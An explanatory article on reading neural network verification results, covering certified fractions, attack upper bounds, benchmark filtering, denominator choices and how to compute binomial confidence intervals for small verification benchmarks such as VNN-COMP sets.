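# Statistical uncertainty and sample size in neural network verification results

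## What a table of verification results contains

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a network behaves as required on every input in a stated region. Ordinary testing counts the network's mistakes on a finite list of inputs, but the region usually holds far more inputs than anyone could try. Demand for verification comes mostly from safety-critical engineering, where networks issue turn advisories to aircraft or estimate how long a mechanical part will last.

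The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has been held yearly since 2020, and its organisers run every team's software on the same problems. The problem sets are small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 sets for the main track, of which 23 hold 200 problems or fewer. Research papers use samples of similar size. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) checked 100 images per network. They also collected eleven papers that report gains in provable robustness. The largest gain in each paper ranged from about 2 to about 10 percentage points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Whether a gap of that size means anything depends on what the numbers in a results table represent and what could have made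 them different.

### Local robustness

Most tables concern a property called local robustness. Take an image x and a network f that computes one score per class; the predicted class, argmax f(x), is the class with the highest score. Fix a small distance ε. The network is locally robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

The property is that no input within distance ε of x changes the predicted class. The norm ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε = 1/255 allows every pixel of an ordinary 8-bit image to shift by one brightness level. An input within that distance that does change the class is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the property. A proof must show that no counterexample exists.

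Some papers, including *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), use the correct label where the formula above has the predicted class. This changes how misclassified images are counted. With the predicted class, a misclassified image can still count as a success if the network gives the same wrong answer for every allowed perturbation. It cannot count as one with the correct label, because the unperturbed image is already a counterexample.

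### Verifiers, instances and outcomes

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a stated property of a neural network or refute it with a counterexample. Each verification task, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a fixed, published set of related instances, such as one digit classifier with 100 images. The time limit is part of the instance because it can affect the result. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that verifiers had 20 seconds per instance for a small text classifier and up to 480 seconds for traffic-sign recognition.

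An instance is verified if the verifier proves the property, falsified if it finds a counterexample, and unknown if it does neither within the time limit. Competition tables also use "unsat" for verified and "sat" for falsified, because the competition's property files describe a counterexample and "unsat" means that no such input exists.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

A modern verifier starts with methods that need little computation. It first runs an attack, a quick search for an input that changes the class, usually guided by the network's gradients and started from random points. If the attack fails, the verifier uses bound propagation, which passes the whole input region through the network layer by layer. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. A positive bound against every rival proves the property,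 but a negative bound is inconclusive because the bounds also cover outputs the network cannot produce. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that Ladner and colleagues describe, stops at this point and returns "unknown". Stronger verifiers continue with branch and bound. They split the problem into parts, compute a tighter bound for each part, discard the parts with a positive bound and split the rest again, until every part has a positive bound, they find a counterexample, or time runs out.

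A small example shows why splitting helps. Suppose the margin is 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x for a single input x between −1 and 1, where ReLU(x), the most common building block of such networks, is the larger of x and 0. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. ReLU(x) is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so the margin is at least −0.5. This bound is inconclusive because it is negative, even though the margin never falls below 0.5. Splitting the input range at x = 0 solves the problem. When x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and the margin is 0.5 − x, which is more than 0.5. When x is 0 or more, ReLU(x) equals x, so the two terms cancel and the margin is exactly 0.5. The lower bound is positive on both parts, so the property holds.

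Sharper bounding methods would settle such a small example without a split. But real networks have thousands of ReLU units, and each split can double the number of parts. Verifying such networks is NP-hard, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. A table therefore contains unknowns even when the verifier is complete, meaning that it would always reach an answer given unlimited time. The share of unknowns depends heavily on the problem. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), with 45 seconds of branch and bound per query, about 1% of the main queries timed out on handwritten digits and 5% on an aircraft-taxiing network. The share can approach half on harder benchmarks.

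### Reading one row

Take an invented row: a verifier ran on 200 images, of which it verified 110, falsified 60 and left 30 unknown.

The certified fraction is the number of verified instances divided by the number of instances counted, here 110/200 = 55%. The attack upper bound is the share of instances with no known counterexample, here (200 − 60)/200 = 70%. No sound verifier can certify more than that. If k of the 30 unknown images are robust, the true robust share of these 200 images is (110 + k)/200. Since k can be anything from 0 to 30, the true share is between 55% and 70%.

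The gap of 15 points comes from the verifier's incompleteness, which left 30 images undecided. A larger sample does not shrink it. On 2,000 images of the same kind, one would expect roughly 1,100 verified, 600 falsified and 300 unknown, which again gives 55% and 70%. More images reduce the uncertainty about each figure, which a confidence interval describes. Tighter bounds, longer time limits or a stronger attack can narrow the gap.

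The reader needs to check the denominator before any of this. Suppose that the network misclassified 20 of the 60 falsified images from the start. An author who leaves them out reports 110/180, or 61.1%, from the same run. The figure that includes them is usually called certified accuracy or verified accuracy. Leaving out the unknowns instead raises the figure further, to 110/170, or 64.7%. The robustness statistics in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* leave out timed-out queries in this way, which matters little at a timeout rate of 1% but would matter a great deal at 15%.

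Two rows from Kaulen and colleagues show how much the results depend on the verifier. Both come from the 2025 benchmark on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won the contest every year from 2021 to 2025. PyRAT comes from the French research institute CEA-List. The unknowns and percentages were calculated for this report from the published counts.

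| Row | Instances | Verified | Falsified | Unknown | Certified fraction | Attack upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 200 | 110 | 60 | 30 | 55% | 70% |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 | 68.5% | 81% |
| PyRAT, TinyImageNet | 200 | 68 | 35 | 97 | 34% | 82.5% |

Both real rows use the same network and images, so the true robust share is the same in both. The certified fraction is nevertheless twice as high for one verifier as for the other, because it depends on the verifier as well as the network. A low value may mean that the network is fragile or only that the proof method is weak. The attack upper bound can use counterexamples from any source, so the 38 that α,β-CROWN found also limit PyRAT's certified fraction to at most 81%.

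The competition's own tables give different percentages, neither of which is a certified fraction. The "solved" column counts both verified and falsified instances, which gives α,β-CROWN 87.5% on this benchmark, and the "score" column sets the best tool's score to 100.

### Four things that could change the row

Suppose that every answer in the row is correct. The counts could still have come out differently, for four reasons.

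- Other instances. The 200 images are a selection, and another 200 would contain a different number of easy ones. This is sampling error. Researchers commonly use a set of inputs to "estimate" a network's wider robustness, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) puts it, with no guarantee for inputs outside the set.
- Another run. Attacks start from random points, and running times fluctuate. In 2025 NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, took 114 seconds to refute one collision-avoidance instance with a nominal limit of 116. A slightly slower run might have left it unknown. An instance that a verifier solves in some runs and not in others is a borderline instance, and the resulting scatter is run-to-run variation.
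- Other hardware. A faster processor finishes more instances before the limit, and different chips round differently. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the property on one machine and not on another.
- Another training seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices made while a network is trained. Le and Cao trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in the seed, all with about 99.4% accuracy. At ε = 0.007 their certified fractions averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

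The training seed belongs on the list only when the claim is about a training method or a type of network. If the claim is about one finished network already installed in a product, there are no other seeds to consider.

### False proofs

A verifier is sound if its "verified" answers are always correct. It commits a soundness error when it answers "verified" although a counterexample exists. Bugs, unsafe shortcuts and rounding in computer arithmetic cause such errors. Confidence intervals don't account for them, because a verifier with a systematic fault will repeat it on a larger sample. Soundness errors also raise the certified fraction, which can make a faulty verifier look strong.

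Some of these errors can be detected using the attack upper bound. On a 2025 benchmark of 1,080 sentence-classification instances, α,β-CROWN verified 433 and falsified the other 647, so the upper bound is 433/1,080, or 40.1%. SobolBox, a tool that samples the network's outputs and whose developer calls its proofs unsound, reported 795 instances as verified, or 73.6%. If the 647 counterexamples are genuine, at least 362 of those 795 answers are false.

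The check fails when nobody has found the counterexample. To test for that case, the α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench, in which every instance has a counterexample that ordinary attacks tend to miss, so the correct certified fraction is zero. In the 2025 contest, NeuralSAT reported 12 of the benchmark's 50 instances as verified, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues scored the contest under two rules for accepting counterexamples. Under the stricter rule, these false proofs appear in the "verified" column and earn points without any penalty.

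### Certificates with a confidence level of their own

Randomized smoothing, another way of certifying robustness, classifies an image by the class that a network predicts most often when random noise is added to the image. It estimates that class from a finite number of noisy copies, so each certificate comes with a confidence level, often 99.9%. This level limits the chance that an unlucky draw of noise led to a wrong certificate for that one image. It does not measure how much the certified fraction would change with a different set of images, so a table based on 200 images still has the sampling error of a 200-image sample, even if each certificate has 99.9% confidence.

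## Deciding what the certified fraction is an estimate of

If a verifier proves 110 of 200 instances, its certified fraction on those 200 is exactly 55%. The figure becomes an estimate when an author uses it to describe something larger, such as the rest of the test set or the strength of the verifier in general. Authors rarely state which they have in mind, although the choice decides whether the figure needs a confidence interval and what the interval has to cover. Four claims are common:

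- Claim A is about a fixed list of instances: "the verifier proved 110 of these 200."
- Claim B is about the whole test set: "the verifier can prove 55% of the 10,000 test images."
- Claim C is about future inputs of the same kind: "the verifier can prove about 55% of the photographs that this network will classify in use."
- Claim D is about a method in general: "this verifier is stronger than its rivals", or "this training method makes networks more provably robust."

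The table lists the changes that could have led to a different figure under each claim.

| Source of variation | A: this list | B: whole test set | C: future inputs | D: method in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another run or other hardware | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Other instances | no | yes, unless the verifier ran on the whole set | yes | yes |
| Another training seed | no | no | no | yes, for a training method |
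| Other networks and benchmarks | no | no | no | yes |

Claim A is only about the listed instances, so only another run or another machine could change the count. Claim B is also subject to sampling error, which shrinks as the verifier covers more of the test set and reaches zero once it has run on all 10,000 instances. The finite population correction accounts for this reduction.

For claim C, sampling error remains even then, because the 10,000 images are a sample of the photographs that the network could be given. The claim also assumes that future inputs will resemble the test set, and no interval accounts for the chance that they won't. If the operator installs a different camera, a narrow interval from the old images is little help.

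Under claim D, the networks are part of the sample too. Running the verifier on a thousand more images for one digit classifier would provide very little evidence about how it performs on an aircraft controller. A claim about a training method must also account for the training seed, which changed certified fractions by tens of percentage points in Le and Cao's experiment.

### The case against error bars

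The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has authors fill in a checklist with each paper. One question is whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) answered "NA" (not applicable) for *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, which presents BICCOS, an addition to α,β-CROWN. They explained that verification results "are deterministic on the benchmarks" and need no error bars. More recently, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) answered "No" to the same question for *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* and added that their main experiments had no error bars to report.

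There is a good case for reporting the certified fraction without a margin of error. A proof that no counterexample exists has no measurement noise, and proving the same property again would add nothing. When a verifier has run on every instance of a published benchmark, the result is a complete count for that benchmark, with no sampling error. Competing verifiers also run on the same instances, so no team can lead because it received easier ones. A confidence interval also has to refer to some larger population. If the designers chose the instances by hand, there may be no such population, and the interval would then have no useful meaning.

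ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, fits this description well. It has ten properties and 45 small networks. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. The 2025 competition included all of them. It did not sample inputs either, because each property covers a whole region of flight situations. In cersyve, another benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the properties concern control systems and must hold everywhere in a bounded state space. One proof settles such a property for that controller, so there is no fraction to estimate.

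### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The argument is right for claim A, provided that the verifier returns the same answers on every run. A count of solved ACAS Xu instances has no sampling error, because the claim covers only the instances on the list.

It fails for claims B and C because a repeatable answer on each instance does nothing about the choice of instances. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two effects for tests of language models, and the same formula works for verification. Let x be the probability that a verifier proves a given instance in one run. If it ran on that instance again and again, the outcome (1 for verified, 0 otherwise) would have variance σ² = x(1 − x). For n instances drawn at random from a large population,

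variance of the certified fraction = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x) measures how much x differs between instances, and E[σ²] is the average variance from rerunning the same instance. For a deterministic verifier, every x is either 0 or 1, so E[σ²] is zero but Var(x) is not.

Suppose a deterministic verifier proves 55% of a large test set. Then Var(x) = 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 and E[σ²] = 0. If an erratic verifier instead proves each instance independently with probability 0.55, then Var(x) = 0 and E[σ²] = 0.2475. The sum is the same, so the two certified fractions vary equally across fresh draws of 200 images. The difference appears only when each verifier runs more than once on one fixed list, because the erratic verifier's count can then change between runs. Determinism therefore removes the error bar for claim A but does not change the one for claim C.

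Miller gives a similar warning about language models. Researchers can make a model's answers repeatable by lowering its "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. In his example, a model takes a true/false test on which its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Lowering the temperature removes the variance between reruns, which was 1/6, but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays at 1/4.

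Miller calls the population in this formula "hypothetical", and the 186 ACAS Xu instances are hard to treat as a sample from any population. For most image benchmarks the population is real, because their designers drew a small number of images from a test set of thousands.

Testing verifiers on the same list of instances makes the comparison fairer and usually more precise, but the result still depends partly on luck, because a different draw might contain more of the instances that suit another verifier.

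Authors who omit error bars often want to claim more than A. In the same checklist, Zhou and colleagues write that they used several benchmarks to show that their results "can generalize to other settings". This is claim D, which the repeatability of each proof doesn't support. Under the guidance beside the question on error bars, "NA" is only for papers without experiments, and authors should state which source of variation their error bars cover, such as the split between training and test data.

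Chiu and colleagues likewise conclude from five networks that their method holds up better than earlier ones on a whole type of network, those trained without a limit on how sharply the output can change with the input. In a side experiment they averaged over 20 inputs "to reduce randomness", which suggests that the choice of inputs affects the results. The missing intervals matter little for their main comparison, because the new method does better on all five networks, by 17 to 57.5 percentage points, and another draw of images is unlikely to reverse gaps of that size. The same reasoning wouldn't justify leaving out intervals for a gain of two or three points.

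### How the instances were chosen

An interval for claim B or C assumes that the instances represent the population in question. A random draw is the safest way to achieve this. For the sentence-classification benchmark safeNLP, the designers built an input region around every positive sentence in two datasets, then selected 1,080 of the resulting tasks at random. The share that a verifier proves is therefore a fair estimate of the share it could prove among all the tasks, pooled across two networks. Collins Aerospace supplies a script with its benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts. Anyone can change the script's random seed to draw new instances and see how much the result changes.

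Many authors take the first 100 or 200 images in the test file. This works as well as a random draw if the order of the file is unrelated to difficulty, but that is worth checking. The makers of MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit dataset, describe the first 5,000 of its 10,000 test images as cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so the first 100 all come from the easier half. Developers may also tune their verifiers to the first 100 images if the whole field uses them for years. The competition partly guards against this by having teams fix their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets.

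In other benchmarks, the designers choose what fraction of instances can be certified. SAT ReLU contains 50 instances with a counterexample and 50 without, so a perfect verifier certifies exactly 50%. That figure reflects how the benchmark was built and does not estimate a rate for any wider population of networks.

Claim D raises the same issue with whole benchmarks instead of images. In 2025 a benchmark entered the competition's regular track if at least half of the participating teams voted for it, and the α,β-CROWN team had proposed at least seven of the 25 scored benchmarks. This is not improper, but the 25 were not a random sample of all verification problems. A lead on them therefore supports claim D only to the extent that they resemble the problems a reader cares about, which no formula can determine.

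### Filtered benchmarks

Several well-known image benchmarks are random draws from a pool that the designers had already filtered. For the CIFAR-100 set, they removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. CROWN is the bound-propagation method that α,β-CROWN builds on, and the designers had also used it to train the two networks. They kept a small proportion of images with known counterexamples, around 18%, to help expose unsound verifiers. They filtered the TinyImageNet set in a similar way.

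The ViT benchmark uses two vision transformers, a type of image classifier. Its designers removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and those for which an attack with 1,000 random restarts found a counterexample. They then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network. Kaulen and colleagues note that this version of the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers because it contains few instances with a counterexample.

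Filtering makes sense for a contest. The time limits on one benchmark can total at most six hours, which leaves room for 216 instances of 100 seconds each. An image that every entrant verifies within a second would take one of those places without helping to rank the entrants. However, the fraction certified after filtering no longer describes the network.

Two hypothetical networks, each with 10,000 test images and a filter like the ViT benchmark's, show how large the effect can be.

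| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Correct, but the attack succeeds | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Proved by the quick method | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Left after filtering | 1,500 | 500 |
| Certified fraction on the filtered set | 60% | 40% |
| Certified accuracy on all 10,000 | 39% | 47% |

The last row follows from a short formula. Let e be the share of the test set that the quick method proves, h the share left after filtering, and q the certified fraction on the filtered images. If the full verifier can also prove everything that the quick method can,

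certified accuracy = e + h × q

For Network 1 this gives 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.39, and for Network 2 it gives 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.47. Network 2 looks worse on the filtered set because most of its provable images were easy enough for the filter to remove.

Filtering also changes the gap between verifiers. Suppose a second verifier proves 50% of Network 1's filtered images, ten points less than the first. If it also proves the 3,000 easy images, its certified accuracy is 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 37.5%. The ten-point gap on the benchmark is 1.5 points on the test set.

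The attack upper bound needs the same caution. Zhou and colleagues list an upper bound of 84% for the 2024 version of the CIFAR-100 set. The designers largely determined that figure when they decided how many attackable images to keep, so the bound for the unfiltered test set could be much lower or higher. The 2025 upper bound of 81% for TinyImageNet has the same problem.

If the instances in a filtered benchmark were drawn at random from the filtered pool, a confidence interval still applies to the share of that pool that the verifier can prove. A reader needs e and h to convert that share into the network's certified accuracy, but the descriptions of the CIFAR-100 and ViT sets give the filtering rules without the number of images each rule removed.

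### What belongs in the denominator

Leaving out misclassified images is also a filter, and a very common one. Two CIFAR-10 networks from Chiu and colleagues, which have identical layers, show its effect. CNN-A-Adv has a published accuracy of 70.5% and a verified accuracy of 49%, while CNN-A-Adv4 has 60.5% and 42%. All four percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 images per network. The counts below are reconstructed on that assumption.

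| | CNN-A-Adv | CNN-A-Adv4 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly classified | 141 | 121 |
| Verified | 98 | 84 |
| Verified, out of all images | 49% | 42% |
| Verified, out of correctly classified images | 69.5% | 69.4% |

CNN-A-Adv leads by seven points when the denominator includes all images, but the lead disappears when it includes only correctly classified ones. Both calculations are correct. The first estimates the chance that the network classifies an image correctly and the verifier can prove the answer robust. The second estimates the chance of a proof given a correct classification. A network can do well on the second by misclassifying the difficult images, which are then left out of the count. Using all images is therefore usually safer for comparing networks.

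Dropping the misclassified images also makes the sample size random, because the number of images CNN-A-Adv will classify correctly out of 200 isn't known beforehand. If its true accuracy is 70.5%, the expected number is 141, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.705 × 0.295), or about 6.4. In roughly 95% of draws, the denominator would fall between 128 and 154. An interval for the 69.5% should therefore use the 141 images that entered the count, and reporting "n = 200" beside it overstates the evidence.

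A researcher who wants a fixed sample size can draw images until 200 are correctly classified, which would take about 284 draws for this network. Certified accuracy is the network's accuracy times the certified fraction among correctly classified images, here 0.705 × 0.695 = 0.49. Measuring accuracy on the entire test set takes little compute, only one pass through the network per image, so the more computationally demanding proofs are needed only to estimate the certified fraction.

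Removing unknowns is harder to justify, because the denominator then depends on the verifier. On the 2025 TinyImageNet benchmark, α,β-CROWN's certified fraction was 34.5 points above PyRAT's. Excluding each tool's unknowns raises the fractions to 137/175 = 78.3% for α,β-CROWN and 68/103 = 66.0% for PyRAT, and the gap shrinks to about 12 points. PyRAT gains more because it left far more instances undecided.

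## Computing a confidence interval for one certified fraction

A verifier that proves 110 of 200 randomly drawn instances has a certified fraction of 55%. The share p that it could prove in the whole population is probably a little higher or lower. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for p, here about 48% to 62%.

The "95%" in a 95% interval describes the method that produced the interval. If many research groups each drew 200 instances from the same population, ran the same verifier and computed an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals should contain p. The percentage that actually contain p is the method's coverage, which is well below 95% for some popular methods. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Position*, a paper on small tests of language models, that people often misread a confidence interval as having a 95% probability of containing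 the true value. Only a Bayesian credible interval has that meaning, and it requires an assumption about p before any data come in.

### The binomial standard error

Score each instance 1 if the verifier proves it and 0 otherwise. A randomly drawn instance scores 1 with probability p, so the average score is p. The score lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance is therefore

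p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent draws add up, so the number of verified instances among n has variance np(1 − p). The certified fraction is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Since p is unknown, the simplest estimate uses the observed 0.55 instead. This gives √(0.55 × 0.45/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

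Because n is under the square root, halving the error takes four times as many instances. An experiment on a digit classifier in *PROVEN* (2018) shows the same scaling. It drew 10, 50 or 100 random images, averaged the largest ε that a verifier could certify for them, and repeated this 100 times for each sample size. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.00165 with 10 images, 0.00076 with 50 and 0.00054 with 100. The last two are close to the 0.00074 and 0.00052 obtained by dividing the first by √5 and √10.

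### Four formulas

Let k be the number of verified instances out of n, p̂ = k/n the certified fraction, and z = 1.96, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its mean.

The Wald interval is the usual textbook formula:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wilson interval starts from the same normal approximation but computes the standard error from each candidate value of p, where Wald uses p̂ throughout. It keeps every p that satisfies |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the limits:

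[k + z²/2 ± z√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the value of p at which k or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value at which k or fewer would. Software finds both from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. If B(q; a, b) is the point below which a share q of the beta distribution with parameters a and b lies, the limits are

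B(0.025; k, n − k + 1) and B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

When k = n, the upper limit is 100%, and when k = 0, the lower limit is 0%.

A Bayesian interval needs a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of p is before the data are observed. With a uniform prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, the 95% credible interval runs from B(0.025; k + 1, n − k + 1) to B(0.975; k + 1, n − k + 1). The Jeffreys interval uses a different prior, which adds ½ to each count instead of 1.

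Three examples show where the methods agree and where they part (own calculation, in percent).

| Verified | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 of 200 | 48.1 to 61.9 | 48.1 to 61.7 | 47.8 to 62.0 | 48.1 to 61.7 |
| 29 of 30 | 90.2 to 103.1 | 83.3 to 99.4 | 82.8 to 99.9 | 83.3 to 99.2 |
| 100 of 100 | 100 to 100 | 96.3 to 100 | 96.4 to 100 | 96.4 to 99.97 |

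In Python, the SciPy call `binomtest(110, 200).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` returns the Wilson interval, and `method="exact"` returns Clopper-Pearson.

### Why the Wald interval fails

The last two rows of the table show the Wald interval's obvious faults. With 29 of 30 verified, the interval extends above 100%. With 100 of 100, it has zero width, even though 100 successes don't prove that the verifier would never fail. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results at random, also gives zero width in this case because every resample contains only successes.

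The Wald formula can also underestimate the standard error in ordinary results, where the fault is less visible. Suppose that p is 90% and the verifier proves 95 of 100 instances, which is not rare. The true standard error is 3.0 points, but the Wald formula gives 2.2 because it uses the observed 95% in place of p. The resulting interval starts at 90.7% and excludes p, while the Wilson interval starts at 88.8% and contains it.

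Coverage also jumps, because k must be a whole number. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that at n = 100 the 95% Wald interval has 95.2% coverage when p is 10.6%, but 91.1% when p is 10.7%. By symmetry, the same figures apply to certified fractions of 89.4% and 89.3%. The drop comes from the outcome in which the verifier proves 94 instances, which has a probability of about 4%. The Wald interval for that outcome starts at 89.35%, so it includes 89.4% but not 89.3%.

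A larger sample does not reliably improve coverage. When p is 0.5% or 99.5%, Brown and colleagues found that coverage falls from 94.5% at n = 591 to 79.2% at n = 592. They also collected rules of thumb from 11 textbooks, such as requiring np and n(1 − p) to be at least 5 or 10. With n = 40 and p = 50%, both products are 20, yet coverage is only 91.9%.

Miller recommends the Wald interval for language-model tests. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for small ones. In their simulations, which drew the true value p uniformly between 0 and 1, the 95% Wald interval at n = 100 contained p only 92.5% of the time. Most verification benchmarks have 100 or 200 instances, so this objection applies to them.

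### Choosing an interval

The Wilson interval is a good default. Brown and colleagues recommend it or the Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they find that these two and the Agresti-Coull interval are nearly the same, and they prefer Agresti-Coull because it is easy to calculate by hand. For a 95% Agresti-Coull interval, one adds two successes and two failures and applies the Wald formula. For example, 110 of 200 becomes 112 of 204, which gives an interval of 48.1% to 61.7%.

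Clopper-Pearson suits a claim that must never have less than 95% coverage, as in a safety case. Its intervals are wider than necessary for most values of p, so Brown and colleagues advise against it for general use. But the guarantee matters near 100%, where the Wilson interval's coverage can fall well below 95%. If p is 99.824%, for example, the verifier proves all 100 instances in a sample with probability 84%. A single failure lowers the Wilson upper limit to 99.823%, just below p, so the interval contains p only 84% of the time.

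A Bayesian interval is right for an author who wants to state the probability that p lies in a given range and is willing to defend the prior. The Wald interval is useful for quick calculations when the sample has thousands of instances and the fraction is far from 0% and 100%.

A perfect score is the easiest case to work by hand. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit after 100 successes in 100 attempts is the p at which such a run has a probability of 2.5%:

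p¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/100) = 96.4%

The result is therefore compatible with a verifier that fails on one instance in 28. An author who only wants a lower limit can put the whole 5% on that side, which gives 0.05^(1/100) = 97.0%. The unmodified Jeffreys interval starts at about 97.5%. Brown and colleagues consider this too high and replace it with the Clopper-Pearson limit of 96.4%.

### Intervals for common sample sizes

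These are 95% Wilson intervals in percent (own calculation). Since 95% of 30 is 28.5, that cell uses 29 of 30 instances.

| Instances | 50% verified | 80% verified | 95% verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33.2 to 66.8 | 62.7 to 90.5 | 83.3 to 99.4 |
| 100 | 40.4 to 59.6 | 71.1 to 86.7 | 88.8 to 97.8 |
| 200 | 43.1 to 56.9 | 73.9 to 85.0 | 91.0 to 97.3 |
| 500 | 45.6 to 54.4 | 76.3 to 83.3 | 92.7 to 96.6 |
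| 1,000 | 46.9 to 53.1 | 77.4 to 82.4 | 93.5 to 96.2 |
| 10,000 | 49.0 to 51.0 | 79.2 to 80.8 | 94.6 to 95.4 |

At 95% verified, the interval extends further below the observed figure than above it. With 100 instances, it extends 6.2 points below and 2.8 points above. These ranges apply to one verifier at a time. Comparing two verifiers on the same instances requires a paired test, which can detect smaller differences than the ranges in the table imply.

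### Claims about a finite test set

The formulas so far treat the population as unlimited, which suits a claim about future inputs. A claim about the 10,000 images of a fixed test set needs the finite population correction. For n instances drawn without replacement from N, it multiplies the standard error by

√((N − n)/(N − 1))

| Instances checked, out of 10,000 | Correction | 95% margin at 50%, uncorrected | Corrected |
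|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.990 | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.949 | ±3.1 points | ±2.9 points |
| 5,000 | 0.707 | ±1.4 points | ±1.0 point |
| 10,000 | 0 | ±1.0 point | 0 |

The margins here come from the Wald formula. For a Wilson interval, the finite-population correction leaves p̂ unchanged and replaces n with n(N − 1)/(N − n). For 200 images out of 10,000, this changes n to 204. The interval for a fraction of 55% rounds to 48.1% to 61.7% with or without the correction, so an author can leave it out at this sample size.

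Tables sometimes mix estimates from a sample of the test set with counts over the whole set. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) compares networks by their error rates on all 10,000 test images, but for one rival network only estimates from 1,000 images were available. Only the estimates have a margin of error for the full test set, of up to 2.9 percentage points.

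### Instances drawn with unequal chances

A binomial interval also requires every instance in the population to have had the same chance of selection. Ladner and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark whose designer deliberately gave instances unequal chances. He first ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each model, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (5%) timed out. He then sorted the instances into four groups by running time to cover a wide range of difficulty. The certified fraction on such a selection is a poor estimate of the fraction on the test set unless each group is weighted by its share of the test set.

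When instances are drawn separately from each group in a test set, the estimate for the whole set is the sum of W × p̂ over the groups, where W is a group's share of the set and p̂ is the fraction of its n sampled instances that the verifier proves. The variance of this estimate is the sum of W²p̂(1 − p̂)/n over the groups. For example, n could be 50 for every group.

| Running time in the first run | Share of test set | Verified | Contribution to the estimate |
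|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 80% | 48 of 50 | 76.8% |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 10% | 45 of 50 | 9.0% |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 5% | 30 of 50 | 3.0% |
| Timed out | 5% | 10 of 50 | 1.0% |

The verifier proved 133 of 200 instances (66.5%), and a Wilson interval on that count would run from 59.7% to 72.7%. The weighted estimate is 89.8%, with a standard error of 2.3 points and an approximate interval of 85.3% to 94.3%. About 93% of the weighted estimate's variance comes from the easiest group, in which 50 sampled images represent 8,000.

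### When some instances are unknown

The intervals above are for the share of instances that the verifier can prove. A reader may care more about the share on which the network is robust, which *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls "true robust accuracy". For the tested instances, that share lies between the certified fraction and the attack upper bound. The same holds for the population behind them, so the sampling error has to go on the outside of both bounds:

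- compute an interval for the certified fraction and keep its lower limit;
- compute an interval for the attack upper bound and keep its upper limit.

In the earlier example of 200 images, 110 were verified, 60 were falsified and 30 were unknown. The estimated range for the network's true robust share runs from 48.1%, the lower Wilson limit for 110 of 200, to 75.9%, the upper Wilson limit for 140 of 200, counting the unknowns as robust. Each limit is wrong in about 2.5% of samples, so the range misses the true share in at most about 5%.

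With ten times as many images and the same proportions, the range would be 52.8% to 72.0%, still wider than the 15-point gap that the unknowns leave.

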